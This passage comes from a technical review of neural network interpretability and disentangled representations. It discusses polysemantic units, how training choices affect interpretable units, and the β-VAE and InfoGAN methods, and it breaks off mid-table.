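However, each training input contained only one active feature. Two features that are never active together can share a unit without adding error, so training does not push them apart. If they were sometimes active together, each such input would produce an error that training could reduce by moving one of them. In real data, most unrelated features are rarely active together, but the formula probably overestimates how many units are shared by features that often appear together.

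Other toy experiments show that the starting point matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) initialized units with negative biases, which keep a unit silent unless its input is strong. Many units became monosemantic even when there were fewer units than features, and the models performed no worse. The number of polysemantic units therefore does not depend only on the shortage of units.

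Researchers disagree about the effect of noise during training. Lecomte and colleagues list it among the causes of incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related hypothesis that disturbances such as dropout, which switches off units at random, encourage a network to keep copies of a feature on several units, so that each unit carries parts of several features. But Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training with noise produced units that were rarely active and specialised in particular features of the data. The outcome may depend on the kind of noise and where it is added.

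### Units that specialise on clusters

Superposition and chance collisions explain why units share features, but not why a unit would specialise in one concept. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) proposes that units specialise when the data fall into groups that each follow their own rule.

In the main example, each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. One block of 25 numbers shows which cluster, another block of 25 contains the number that determines the right answer for that cluster, and the remaining ten are irrelevant. The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 units and receives the inputs and the right answers, but no cluster labels.

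Abedsoltan and colleagues count a unit as specialised if its incoming weights point almost entirely towards the two numbers that matter for one cluster. They then measure its share of activity as

M = E[h² | own cluster] / Σ E[h² | cluster r]

where h is the unit's activation and the sum runs over all clusters r. A unit that responded equally to every cluster would score 1/25, or 0.04. They call M the monosemanticity score and report how many specialised units exceed 0.5. The results depended heavily on the nonlinear function:

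| Nonlinear function | Specialised, share of active units | M above 0.5, share of specialised units | Both, share of active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | about 10% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | about 36% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | about 42% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | about 41% |

A unit is "active" here if it belongs to the smallest group that accounts for almost all of the hidden layer's importance. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, essentially no units counted as specialised, so the specialisation results from training.

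They also prove that units specialise in a simplified case with ReLU and very small starting weights. Early in training, the units hardly affect one another. Each one moves towards whatever direction best predicts the answer given its starting point, and every stable direction of this kind belongs to a single cluster. Which cluster a unit ends up with depends on its random start, and all clusters are equally likely. With K clusters, a layer of

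m ≥ K log(K/η)

units covers all of them with probability at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, 196 units are enough.

The proof concerns the direction of a unit's weights and does not show that the unit is inactive for other clusters. With GELU, more than half of the specialised units got most of their activity from clusters other than their own. Each input in these experiments also belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a real image can contain several concepts, such as a bed, a lamp and a wall in a photograph of a bedroom.

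Abedsoltan and colleagues also argue that specialisation helps networks learn from less data. They prove that the number of examples a suitably fitted network needs grows only polynomially with the number of clusters, while a method that looks for one set of important directions for all the data needs far more. This does not conflict with the rotation test, in which the later layers learned from activity that an aligned network had already computed. Specialisation could help a network find useful features even if later layers can use those features equally well along any axes. But the proof compares the network with a different type of method, so it does not show that a network with mixed units would learn more slowly.

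### Where the accounts disagree

The explanations for polysemantic units make different predictions about what would separate the meanings:

| Why a unit has several meanings | Would rotating the layer separate them? | Would more units help? |
|---|---|---|
| Features are at right angles but not on the unit axes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| There are more features than dimensions | No, some would still overlap | Yes, once there is room for all the features |
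| Two features started on the same unit | No, they lie on the same line | Yes, but only gradually |

The rotated AlexNet layer is a clear case of the first kind of mixing, because its new axes respond to several concepts and undoing the rotation restores the original detectors. The original units may still respond to several concepts for either of the other reasons.

According to the formula for chance collisions, sharing declines slowly as units are added. For 256 features, the expected number of shared units falls below one only above 16,384 units, or 64 times the number of features. If features shared units only because there were too few units, sharing should stop much earlier. The cluster theory predicts that extra units will be duplicates, because it assigns a cluster to each unit. The model of chance collisions instead assigns a unit to each feature, so some units get two features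 and others get none.

The accounts also differ on whether the optimiser matters. If Adam causes the alignment in the residual stream, training with SGD should remove it. Hidden units behind a nonlinear function should remain aligned under either optimiser, because the network's design favours alignment there.

Predictions about width are hard to test because nobody knows how many features a real network has. It is easier to check which features share a unit. If features share units because the network has too few of them, the pairs that share should be ones that rarely appear together, and the most important features should have units to themselves. If features share units by chance, the pairs should differ each time researchers train the network from a new random start. Repeated training alone cannot distinguish these explanations, however, because a network with too few units may also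 have many equally good pairings.

In language models, it is difficult even to count the concepts a neuron responds to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when it responds to one word with several senses. A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may just track the word, and explaining that requires neither superposition nor a chance collision.

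## Which training choices change the number of interpretable units

In 2017, Zhou and colleagues tested several training choices one at a time. Their baseline was an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, and they compared versions of it by the number of unique detectors in conv5, the last convolutional layer. Later studies cover hundreds of networks, but most of them differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which difference mattered.

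### Training time

The baseline trained for 300,000 iterations of 256 photographs each, or about 32 passes through the 2.4 million training photographs. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 iterations, just over one pass. One unit already matched snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass.

Some units changed concept during training. Two matched roads at first, but later one matched cars and the other airplanes, possibly because roads and runways look alike and often surround those objects. Zhou and colleagues found no general progression from simple concepts to complex ones. The units in conv5 did not go through a stage of matching textures or materials before they matched objects and parts.

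### Random starts, dropout and batch normalisation

Zhou and colleagues then trained the same architecture with other settings:

| Version | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats from new random weights | about 50.0% each | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | Far fewer |

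Changing the starting weights had little effect on the number of interpretable units in the repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a large difference between versions. However, only one network seems to have been trained without dropout, and only one with batch normalisation.

This AlexNet used dropout, which randomly switches off units, only in its fully connected layers, which come after conv5. Removing dropout must therefore have changed the conv5 detectors indirectly, through the error signal that the later layers pass back. The loss of object detectors also fits poorly with the hypothesis that dropout makes networks spread each feature over several units, because removing dropout should then have produced more object detectors.

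Batch normalisation had the largest effect. It rescales each unit's activation a during training:

a′ = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

Batch normalization uses each unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch, along with two numbers, γ and β, that the network learns for each unit. Engineers use it because it speeds up training. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its effect resembles that of their rotation test, because it lets a network rotate its axes more easily, but they did not test this.

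A weakness of the conjecture is its assumption that batch normalisation "whitens" a layer's activity. In a fully whitened layer, all units have the same variance and none are correlated, so rotating the axes leaves these statistics unchanged. Batch normalisation equalises the variances but does not remove the correlations. If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives variances of 1.5 and 0.5, so the original axes can still be distinguished from the rotated ones.

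Batch normalisation's rescaling also can't directly lower a unit's score, because Network Dissection uses only the positions where the unit's activation is highest, and multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change those positions. The network with batch normalisation must have learned different features, but it is unclear why.

### Why networks with batch normalisation still rank first

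When Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation throughout, so their high rank seems to contradict the AlexNet result.

ResNet probably has many unique detectors partly because it is large. The last stage of ResNet-152, the version Zhou and colleagues used, outputs 2,048 channels, compared with 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet. More units have more chances to match a concept, and they acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first, and the standard VGG-16 has no batch normalisation.

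The ratio of matched concepts to units has the opposite bias. It tends to fall as a layer gets wider, even if every unit is equally selective, because several units can match the same concept. If one layer matches 100 concepts with 512 units and another matches 150 with 2,048, the second has the higher count, but its ratio is 7%, compared with 20% for the first.

ResNet's first place in the ranking does not show whether batch normalisation reduces its number of detectors. ResNet may rank first because of its size or depth, and might have more detectors without batch normalisation. Training several copies of VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation would be a better test, because the layers would keep the same width.

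### Making layers wider and networks deeper

Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on 365 kinds of scene. It was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard network but had many more unique detectors in conv5. They also trained a version in which every convolutional layer except the first was three times as wide. This version was about half a percentage point more accurate than the standard network and had more detectors in all its convolutional layers.

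Widening conv5 further, from 768 units to 1,024 or 2,048, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. The wider layers may also have learned concepts that were missing from the list of labels.

The gain from 256 to 768 units may not be due to width alone. The wide networks also had no fully connected layers. They averaged each conv5 activation map and computed the scene scores directly from these averages. Training may push units that feed directly into the scores more strongly to carry useful information individually. The two effects can't be separated because the comparison did not include a 256-unit network with the same change. The comparison between 768 and 2,048 units doesn't have this problem.

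Zhou and colleagues conclude that greater depth encourages complex concepts to emerge, but the effect of depth is harder to isolate because the deeper architectures in their comparison also differ in width, connections and normalisation. Within each architecture, later layers had more object and scene detectors than earlier ones. This is good evidence that detecting objects takes several stages of processing, but weaker evidence that adding layers to an existing architecture would produce more detectors.

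### Training data and fine-tuning

Networks trained on scene photographs had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects, probably because objects help to identify scenes.

The scoring method may exaggerate the difference between scene networks and ImageNet networks. Many of the labelled test images come from ADE, a collection of scenes, so the list of concepts suits scene networks. The count of unique detectors also misses fine distinctions between animals, because units for different breeds of dog would together count as only one concept. Dataset size may also contribute to the difference, since ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs and the scene datasets have 1.6 or 2.4 million.

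Fine-tuning means taking a network trained on one dataset and continuing to train it on another. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet from ImageNet to scenes and from scenes to ImageNet. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 (54%) kept their concept after the move to scenes, and 135 (53%) did after the move to ImageNet. The number of object concepts fell and then rose during fine-tuning on scenes, but slowly declined during fine-tuning on ImageNet.

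Most units that changed moved to something that looked similar. For the 117 units that changed in the move from ImageNet to scenes, the researchers compared the old and new concepts:

| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing obvious | 8 |

One unit first matched white dogs, then "white", then "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. Two others changed from matching dogs to matching horses and cows. This suggests that fine-tuning adapts existing units more than it replaces them. Some of the changes may be smaller than they appear, because each unit gets only its best-matching label. If two concepts fit a unit almost equally well, a slight change in its activity can switch the label.

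The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and did so faster.

### Two changes to a GAN

Generators respond to training choices too. In 2018, Bau and colleagues compared three versions of a Progressive GAN by counting matches in layer 4.

When the discriminator was given a measure of how much the pictures in a batch differ from one another, the generator's units matched over 40% more different objects, parts and materials. This measure makes generated pictures easier to recognise if the generator keeps producing similar ones. Adding pixel normalisation, which scales the activity of all units at each position to a fixed overall size, then raised the number of units that matched a concept by 19%. The two percentages are not comparable, because the first is an increase in concepts and the second is an increase in units.

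The pictures also became more realistic with each change, which makes the unit counts harder to compare. Bau and colleagues scored each generator on its own pictures. A generator that never produces lamps cannot have a unit that matches them, so more varied pictures allow more matches even if the units are organised in the same way. The segmentation network probably also makes fewer mistakes on realistic pictures.

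The result for pixel normalisation helps interpret the one for batch normalisation. Pixel normalisation depends only on the overall size of the activity at a position, so it does not favour the unit axes over other directions. If freedom to rotate the axes were enough to destroy interpretable units, adding pixel normalisation should have reduced their number, but the number increased.

### Nine networks tested on people

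By 2023, image models were much larger than AlexNet and learned from far more data. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the added size and data had made the models' units easier to understand.

One test of interpretability measures how well people can predict a unit's response. Each participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The unit's score was the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. The example images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images optimised to produce extreme activations in others. The test does not require a name for what the unit responds to, so a unit can score well without matching any concept on a list.

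The nine networks allowed several comparisons:

| Difference | Networks |
|---|---|
| Overall size | From GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 |
| Basic design | ViT-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs, and CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million images with captions |
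| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 with and without it |

Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, choosing 84 units at random from each and showing each unit to 30 people. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved the scores. ConvNeXt and ViT scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but showed no relationship with people's scores.

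The effect of training data is harder to isolate than the other effects, because the CLIP models learned from captions, while the ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-B learned from object labels. In the two CLIP models, later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones, unlike in most other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder, but the captions could also be responsible.

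Adversarial training uses images slightly altered to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist such changes. It clearly raised ResNet-50's score when the examples were synthetic pictures, and only GoogLeNet did about as well. Synthetic pictures of an ordinary network's units often contain patterns that mean nothing to people, and adversarial training reduces these patterns. The training may therefore have made the pictures clearer without making the units more selective. Photographs were still more helpful than synthetic pictures for every network.

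The test that produced scores of around 80% was easy because the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic examples they were close to guessing. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder ones.

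The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak. This makes the objection less likely to hold but does not rule it out, since two kinds of response can overlap in one smooth distribution.

### Seventy million units

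Testing people is expensive, so the same group later automated the test. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used DreamSim, a measure of image similarity based on human judgements, to choose between the two new photographs.

Let E⁺ be the examples that activate the unit strongly and E⁻ those that activate it weakly. For a new image q, s(q, E) is its average similarity to a set of examples. If q⁺ is the more activating of the two new images and q⁻ the less activating one, the program computes

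Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

Here p is the estimated probability of a correct choice, and α is a constant that matches the program's confidence to human results. If the two images resemble the examples equally, p is 0.5. The machine interpretability score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

Across individual units, the score's correlation with the human results was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate is possible given the noise in the human data. They also used the score to choose units that nobody had tested. People found the units with the highest scores easier to interpret than random ones, and those with the lowest scores harder.

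Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models for interpretability. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units had similar scores in most models, and the averages differed mainly because some models had more units with low scores. In the models with the widest spread of scores, one group of units scored only slightly above chance.

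More accurate models tended to have lower average interpretability scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores between models. The models also differ in architecture, training data and age, so the comparison does not show that gaining accuracy makes units harder to understand.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to have features that were more useful for classifying other sets of photographs. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters in that comparison, so the difference in training could have produced much of the correlation. The studies also measured different things. A large network can have more object detectors in total and still have a lower average score if it also has many more units that are hard to understand.

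Wider layers scored higher in the large comparison, especially among convolutional and fully connected layers. This fits the idea that units share features because there are too few units, but layers also tend to get wider with depth. The effect of depth was less regular, with average scores falling over the first fifth of a network, rising through most of the rest, and dropping again in the last tenth. Units in convolutional layers scored slightly higher than those in batch normalisation layers. This comparison shows where in a network the units are clearest, but not how removing batch normalisation would affect them.

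The researchers also tracked a ResNet-50 over 100 training passes through ImageNet. Its average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass, mainly because of the later layers, then declined while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as the colour blue, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

This peak occurs at about the time object detectors first appeared in AlexNet. The two results can be consistent because MIS is high for any pattern that makes a unit's images look alike, while the AlexNet study counted matches with particular concepts. A unit might score highly for "blue" early on and match an object less clearly later. Class selectivity in the early layers of ResNet-50 followed a similar course in Ranadive and colleagues' experiments.

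A single score cannot distinguish a vague unit from one that responds clearly to two different things. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures how clear a unit's examples are, whether the unit has several distinct meanings, and how much duplication a set of concepts contains. Comparing training methods on these measures could show whether recent models score low because their units are vague or because their units have several meanings.

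### Scale, activation functions and optimisers in 2026

In several families of image models, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that neurons shared between models became more numerous and clearer as the models got larger, while the growing majority of other neurons became less clear. An average over all neurons could therefore hide this effect of scale, staying flat or falling even as the number of clear neurons increased.

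In Abedsoltan and colleagues' experiments, far fewer units specialised with the ReLU activation function than with GELU, but these were small networks trained on artificial clusters. People understood the units of ViT and ConvNeXt, which both use GELU, less well than those of GoogLeNet, which uses ReLU. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not refute the result, but it shows that GELU alone does not guarantee clearer units.

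The evidence about optimisers is even less direct, because the work on Adam concerns coordinates that stand out in the residual stream, and these need not match concepts. To learn whether Adam increases the number of interpretable units, researchers would need to train the same network with Adam and with another optimiser, then score the units in each for interpretability.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

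All these experiments compare networks that also differ at least slightly in their outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce virtually the same output after different kinds of training.

Each network draws a single picture by computing each pixel's colour separately. It takes the pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each hidden unit also has one value at every pixel, so a single image shows everything the unit does.

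The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made random changes to the networks that generated the chosen pictures, sometimes adding units or connections. Users had no set target, and one line of pictures eventually produced a picture of a skull.

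Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), to draw the same skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal units look different.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. It uses only 24 distinct patterns, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network has many more patterns, most of which look irregular, and none of its 12 hidden layers represents the skull's two sides as symmetrical.

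The two networks also differ when a single weight is varied. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, every weight distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose each network's best examples and published the full set of changes.

They call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms for things that are really the same, such as the two sides of the skull, and entangled because these mechanisms interfere with things that should be independent of them. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

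The SGD network may contain orderly features along directions other than its unit axes, as the rotated AlexNet layer did. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because many of the network's patterns contain fine detail that looks nothing like a skull. They also examined the directions along which the activity varies most, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network still changed in meaningful ways, while the SGD network did not. The test with random weight changes is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a choice of axes. The directions of greatest variation need not match concepts, so examining them could miss an orderly feature.

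The cause of the difference is less certain. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before the skull itself, so later changes could build on it. The SGD network was trained directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the order of learning and the lack of a fixed target both matter. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used NEAT to evolve networks that reproduced given Picbreeder images. These networks were larger and less efficient than the originals, which suggests that evolution alone does not produce tidy networks.

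Picbreeder also favoured networks that respond well to changes in their weights. In each generation, users saw pictures from altered networks and kept the ones they liked, so a network whose pictures were ruined by small changes was unlikely to have many descendants. SGD applied no such pressure, since it only rewarded a match with the target picture. The evolved network's orderly response to weight changes may therefore result partly from direct selection. If so, training that rewarded this property might produce it in ordinary networks too.

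The experiment is also very small. Kumar and colleagues analysed three Picbreeder images, the skull and two others, and trained each network on only one image. They compare the whole image to all of a language model's answers, and each pixel to a single answer. But a language model learns from many examples of the same regularity, while the SGD network learned from one skull, with nothing in particular to make it treat the two sides alike.

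Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes from behaviour. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with the model using separate mechanisms for different objects, but the answers alone cannot show whether it did. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that it could have developed one general method for adding, or just learned enough separate methods to cover the common cases.

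They also suggest that fractured and entangled circuits probably cause superposition and units with several meanings. But in the toy models of superposition, the most accurate solution can be for several features to share a unit, so a unit with several meanings is not necessarily a sign of poor organisation.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms. Many different internal representations can give the same outputs on ordinary data, but fewer of them also give the same predictions about the effects of an intervention. Fractured representations arise among those that match only on ordinary data. This explains why accuracy tests would miss the problem, but the paper adds no new evidence that large models have it.

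More data might solve the problem even if the hypothesis is right about small networks. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and many more, to see whether it eventually represents symmetry once and uses it for all of them. If the number of separate mechanisms instead grew with the number of skulls, that would support their concern about large models better than a single picture can.

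## Training latent variables to separate factors of variation

Researchers have also tried to train generative models in which each latent variable controls one factor, such as a shape's position or size. The best-known attempts used no labels and relied on an extra term in the training objective.

### InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the input of a GAN into ordinary noise z and a short code c, whose entries should each control something recognisable. Since an ordinary generator could simply ignore the code, they added a term to the GAN objective V(D, G), which the discriminator D tries to raise and the generator G tries to lower:

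V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c))

Here I is the mutual information between the code and the picture, and λ sets its weight. The generator lowers the total by producing pictures from which the code is easy to recover.

Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so a third network, Q, tries to guess the code from the picture x. It shares most of its layers with the discriminator. Its guesses give a lower limit,

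I(c; G(z, c)) ≥ E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c)

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before Q receives the picture. Training raises this limit instead of the mutual information itself.

For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten equally likely values and two continuous codes. The ten-valued code has an uncertainty of log 10, or about 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the lower bound on mutual information quickly reached that maximum. This code mostly selected the digit. When they matched each of its values to a digit, it classified real digits with 5% error. The continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width.

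The extra term ensures that the codes affect the picture, but it does not give each code a single meaning. Suppose the position of a shape depends on c₁ + c₂ and its size on c₁ − c₂. Q could still recover both codes, so the mutual information would be as high as if each code controlled one factor. Choosing a code with ten values probably helped with the digits, because the data have ten classes.

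### The β-VAE objective

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained such networks to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − β D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x from the latent variables z. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(z | x), the encoder's output for one image, and p(z), a fixed prior in which all latent variables are independent and normally distributed. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty for storing information about the image in z.

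Take pictures of a white square that varies in horizontal position and size. For each picture, the encoder gives every latent variable a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. The divergence for one latent variable is

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every picture, the latent variable carries no information and its penalty is zero. To store the position, the encoder has to give different pictures different values of μ and keep σ small. With σ = 0.1 and a total variance of 1 across all pictures, the average penalty is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Halving σ adds another 0.69 nats. At β = 4, this extra precision lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 2.8 nats. A more precise position often improves it that much, because a square drawn a few pixels off has many wrong pixels along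 its edges. A more precise size improves it less, so size gets a noisier latent variable, or none if β is very high.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, measured this order of priority on simple white shapes. They increased the total information the model stored from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model stored only the two position coordinates. It began to store size at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. Because the model received the true factors as input, the experiment shows which factors are worth storing first but not whether a network can find them.

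A separate test with real encoders used pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

### How well β-VAE scored

Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation, a collection now known as dSprites. To score a model, they drew pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. They averaged the differences between the pictures' latent variables over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicted the shared factor from this average.

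| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, which uses some supervision | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical linear method that finds the directions in which data vary most, did better here than InfoGAN, which suggests that the test is lenient. For example, if a two-number code mixes position and size by a rotation of 30 degrees, holding position fixed reduces the variation of the first number more than that of the second, and holding size fixed does the opposite. With enough pairs, the classifier could tell which factor was fixed almost every time, even though both numbers depend on both factors.

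If β is too low or too high, the latent variables mix factors, and high values also blur the reconstructions. Training uses no labels, but selecting a good model requires labels or human judgement. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing β with the help of some labels, or by changing one latent variable at a time and inspecting the pictures.

The blur, at least, seems avoidable. Burgess and colleagues proposed letting the model store more information as training goes on. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports a similar approach, in which lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites gave both sharp reconstructions and well-separated factors.

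### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can find the true factors of variation from unlabelled images without making assumptions about both the model and the data.

A rotation is enough to show why. Let z₁ be the position of a square and z₂ its size, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

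These also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent normal variables too. A decoder that turns u back into z and then draws the square produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, but changing u₁ alone now alters both position and size. A square of average size that lies one unit to the right has the code (1, 0) in the first model and (0.71, −0.71) in the second.

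A method that learns only from the pictures cannot identify which of the two models produced them. If its latent variables match either z or u, they mix the entries of the other. Similarly, a classifier's answers stay the same when its hidden layer is rotated.

The theorem covers any set of independent, continuous factors, including those that are not normally distributed. If position and size are spread evenly over a square, a plain rotation would tilt the square, and the change would be detectable. But one can stretch each factor until it is normally distributed, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The result fills the original square evenly and still mixes the factors.

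The theorem does not rule out success in practice. The second decoder may be harder to learn than the first, and a training method may tend to produce the version that people find natural. Locatello and colleagues therefore also tested how reliably existing methods produce that version.

### More than 12,000 models

They compared β-VAE with five variants. Averaged over all images, the divergence term in the β-VAE objective is equal to

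I(x; z) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the distribution of the latent variables over the whole data set. A high β therefore penalises all information about the image, as well as any dependence between latent variables. Two of the variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on only the dependence, measured by the total correlation

D(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d))

This is zero if the latent variables are independent. It is also zero for the rotated code u, so the penalty cannot solve the problem by itself.

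Locatello and colleagues trained each of the six methods at six penalty strengths, on seven data sets, from 50 random starts, which made 12,600 models in all. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the random start. Because of the random start, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

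Without labels, they found no reliable way to pick the good runs. Quantities that anyone can compute, such as the reconstruction error or the total correlation, had no consistent relationship with the scores. They also tried to choose a method and penalty strength on labelled data and reuse them elsewhere. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model:

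| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Only the first figure is much better than a coin toss, and it requires labels for the very data the researcher wants to study.

As the penalty grew, random samples from the encoder became less correlated, which was part of what the penalties' designers intended. However, researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated.

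*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer study, covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. The 2019 study was limited to models with the same architecture and ten latent variables, and it did not include InfoGAN. Other penalty strengths might also have favoured other methods.

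In their 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues also questioned whether disentanglement is useful. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably allow a classifier to learn the factors from fewer examples. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models separated the factors well. A year later, they cited studies that had found disentanglement useful for fairness, visual reasoning and robotics.

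### Why β-VAEs often line up with the factors

Given the theorem, β-VAEs separate factors surprisingly often. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification in the encoder. The objective would treat all rotations of the latent variables alike if the encoder could add any kind of normally distributed noise, but in practice it adds noise to each variable independently. Rolínek and colleagues assume that engineers chose this restriction for convenience.

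In a simplified version of their example, noise with variance σ_p² in the position variable adds 16σ_p² to the reconstruction error, while noise with variance σ_s² in the size variable adds only σ_s². The divergence term penalizes low noise, and holding it at a fixed value in effect fixes the product σ_pσ_s, say at 0.01. The lowest possible error is then 0.08, reached when the noise's standard deviation is four times as large for size as for position. If the latent variables are rotated by 45 degrees, noise in either one disturbs position and size equally. The model can no longer reduce the error by allowing more noise in size and less in position, so the lowest error rises to 0.17.

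Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version of this for small changes around each image. The encoder's noise favours decoders in which different latent variables change the image in directions at right angles to one another, much as PCA would choose them. They tested the explanation by training a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated. These are their results on dSprites:

| Model | Disentanglement (0 to 1) | Distance from right angles |
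|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
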